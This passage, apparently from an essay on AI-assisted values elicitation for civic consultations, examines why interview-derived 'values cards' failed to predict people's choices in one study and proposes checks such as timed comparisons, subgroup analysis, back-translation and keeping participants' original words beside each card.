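An hour of conversation made no reliable difference. The sample was small, but the margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Without the last two rows, a reader might have taken the 40 per cent score as a sign that the interview worked, since random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would get only 25 to 33 per cent.

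To find out why, Su and colleagues had a model from another company examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality, since GPT-5 identified people's self-reported type in two guesses 54 per cent of the time with the follow-up questions and 33 per cent without them. People had described what they were like in general, but not what they would do when two things they cared about conflicted. Marian's card about not being frightened alone could likewise describe her well in general and still be wrong about the man who turns to the wall.

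Values cards may still be useful for prediction despite this result. The AI in this study asked about people's lives in general, whereas Moral Graph Elicitation asks about one specific question, and a card about buses should be a better guide to opinions about buses. But more specific questions may not help. Su and colleagues gave 26 of the participants four fixed questions about matters such as a forced compromise or a rule they had broken, and the predictions were no better. A faithful card can also lead to a wrong prediction, because two people with the same value can weigh it differently against the cost of a bus. People may even answer the same dilemma differently a week later, so researchers should repeat some of the questions to find out how accurate any prediction could be.

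If people form their values by putting them into words, the timing of the test matters. A card could fail to predict what Peter said last week because he has since made up his mind. It could also predict what he says tomorrow because he is trying to be consistent with the card. The organiser could ask about half of the cases before the interview and the other half afterwards, choosing at random which half comes first. If the card predicted only the later answers, the interview probably changed his view. Residents who answered both halves without an interview would show how much opinions shift anyway.

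### Comparing groups and keeping the original words

To detect articulacy bias, organisers need to report each of these results separately by education and by the language a participant speaks most comfortably. This takes more people than most trials recruit. A researcher needs about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 70 per cent of one group picking the right card and 60 per cent of the other, but the whole Moral Graph Elicitation trial had only 500 people.

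Translated cards need a separate check. If the neighbour from Gdańsk speaks Polish to the chatbot and the council receives an English card, the Polish translation she approves may differ from the English. A bilingual reader who has not seen the interview could translate the English card back into Polish for her to judge. Comparing groups can also mislead if some participants are still forming their values. Joan may recognise her card more often than Peter recognises his because she settled the question years ago, even if the chatbot served both equally well.

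The easiest safeguard is to keep the participant's own words beside the draft. Each line of a card could appear next to the sentence it came from, and the chatbot could mark any line that has no source. The line about "loyalty and blessing" in the card about religious adherence would have had no source. Peter could then compare two short texts instead of relying on his memory, and an official could see what the model had added.

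Quotations can make a wrong card more persuasive, though. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on an AI's explanation of what it has inferred. Su and colleagues found a similar problem with their automated auditors. An auditor given the participants' answers found supporting evidence for 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. Without the answers, the auditor found evidence in about half of all cases, and predictions from the full interview were hardly more accurate in those cases than in the rest. Someone who has already seen the card will probably find a sentence to support it. A better check is to give the interview to a reader who has not seen the card and ask which of several cards it supports.

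A strict comparison with Peter's original words would count any new thought as an error, because those words show where he started. If the chatbot asked whether he would accept grocery deliveries and he replied "she'd still be sat there", the card could fairly say that company matters more to him than convenience, although he had never compared the two before. The full transcript would show that the chatbot raised the question and that Peter answered with his own reason. If he had only typed "yes", there would be much less evidence for the same line on the card.
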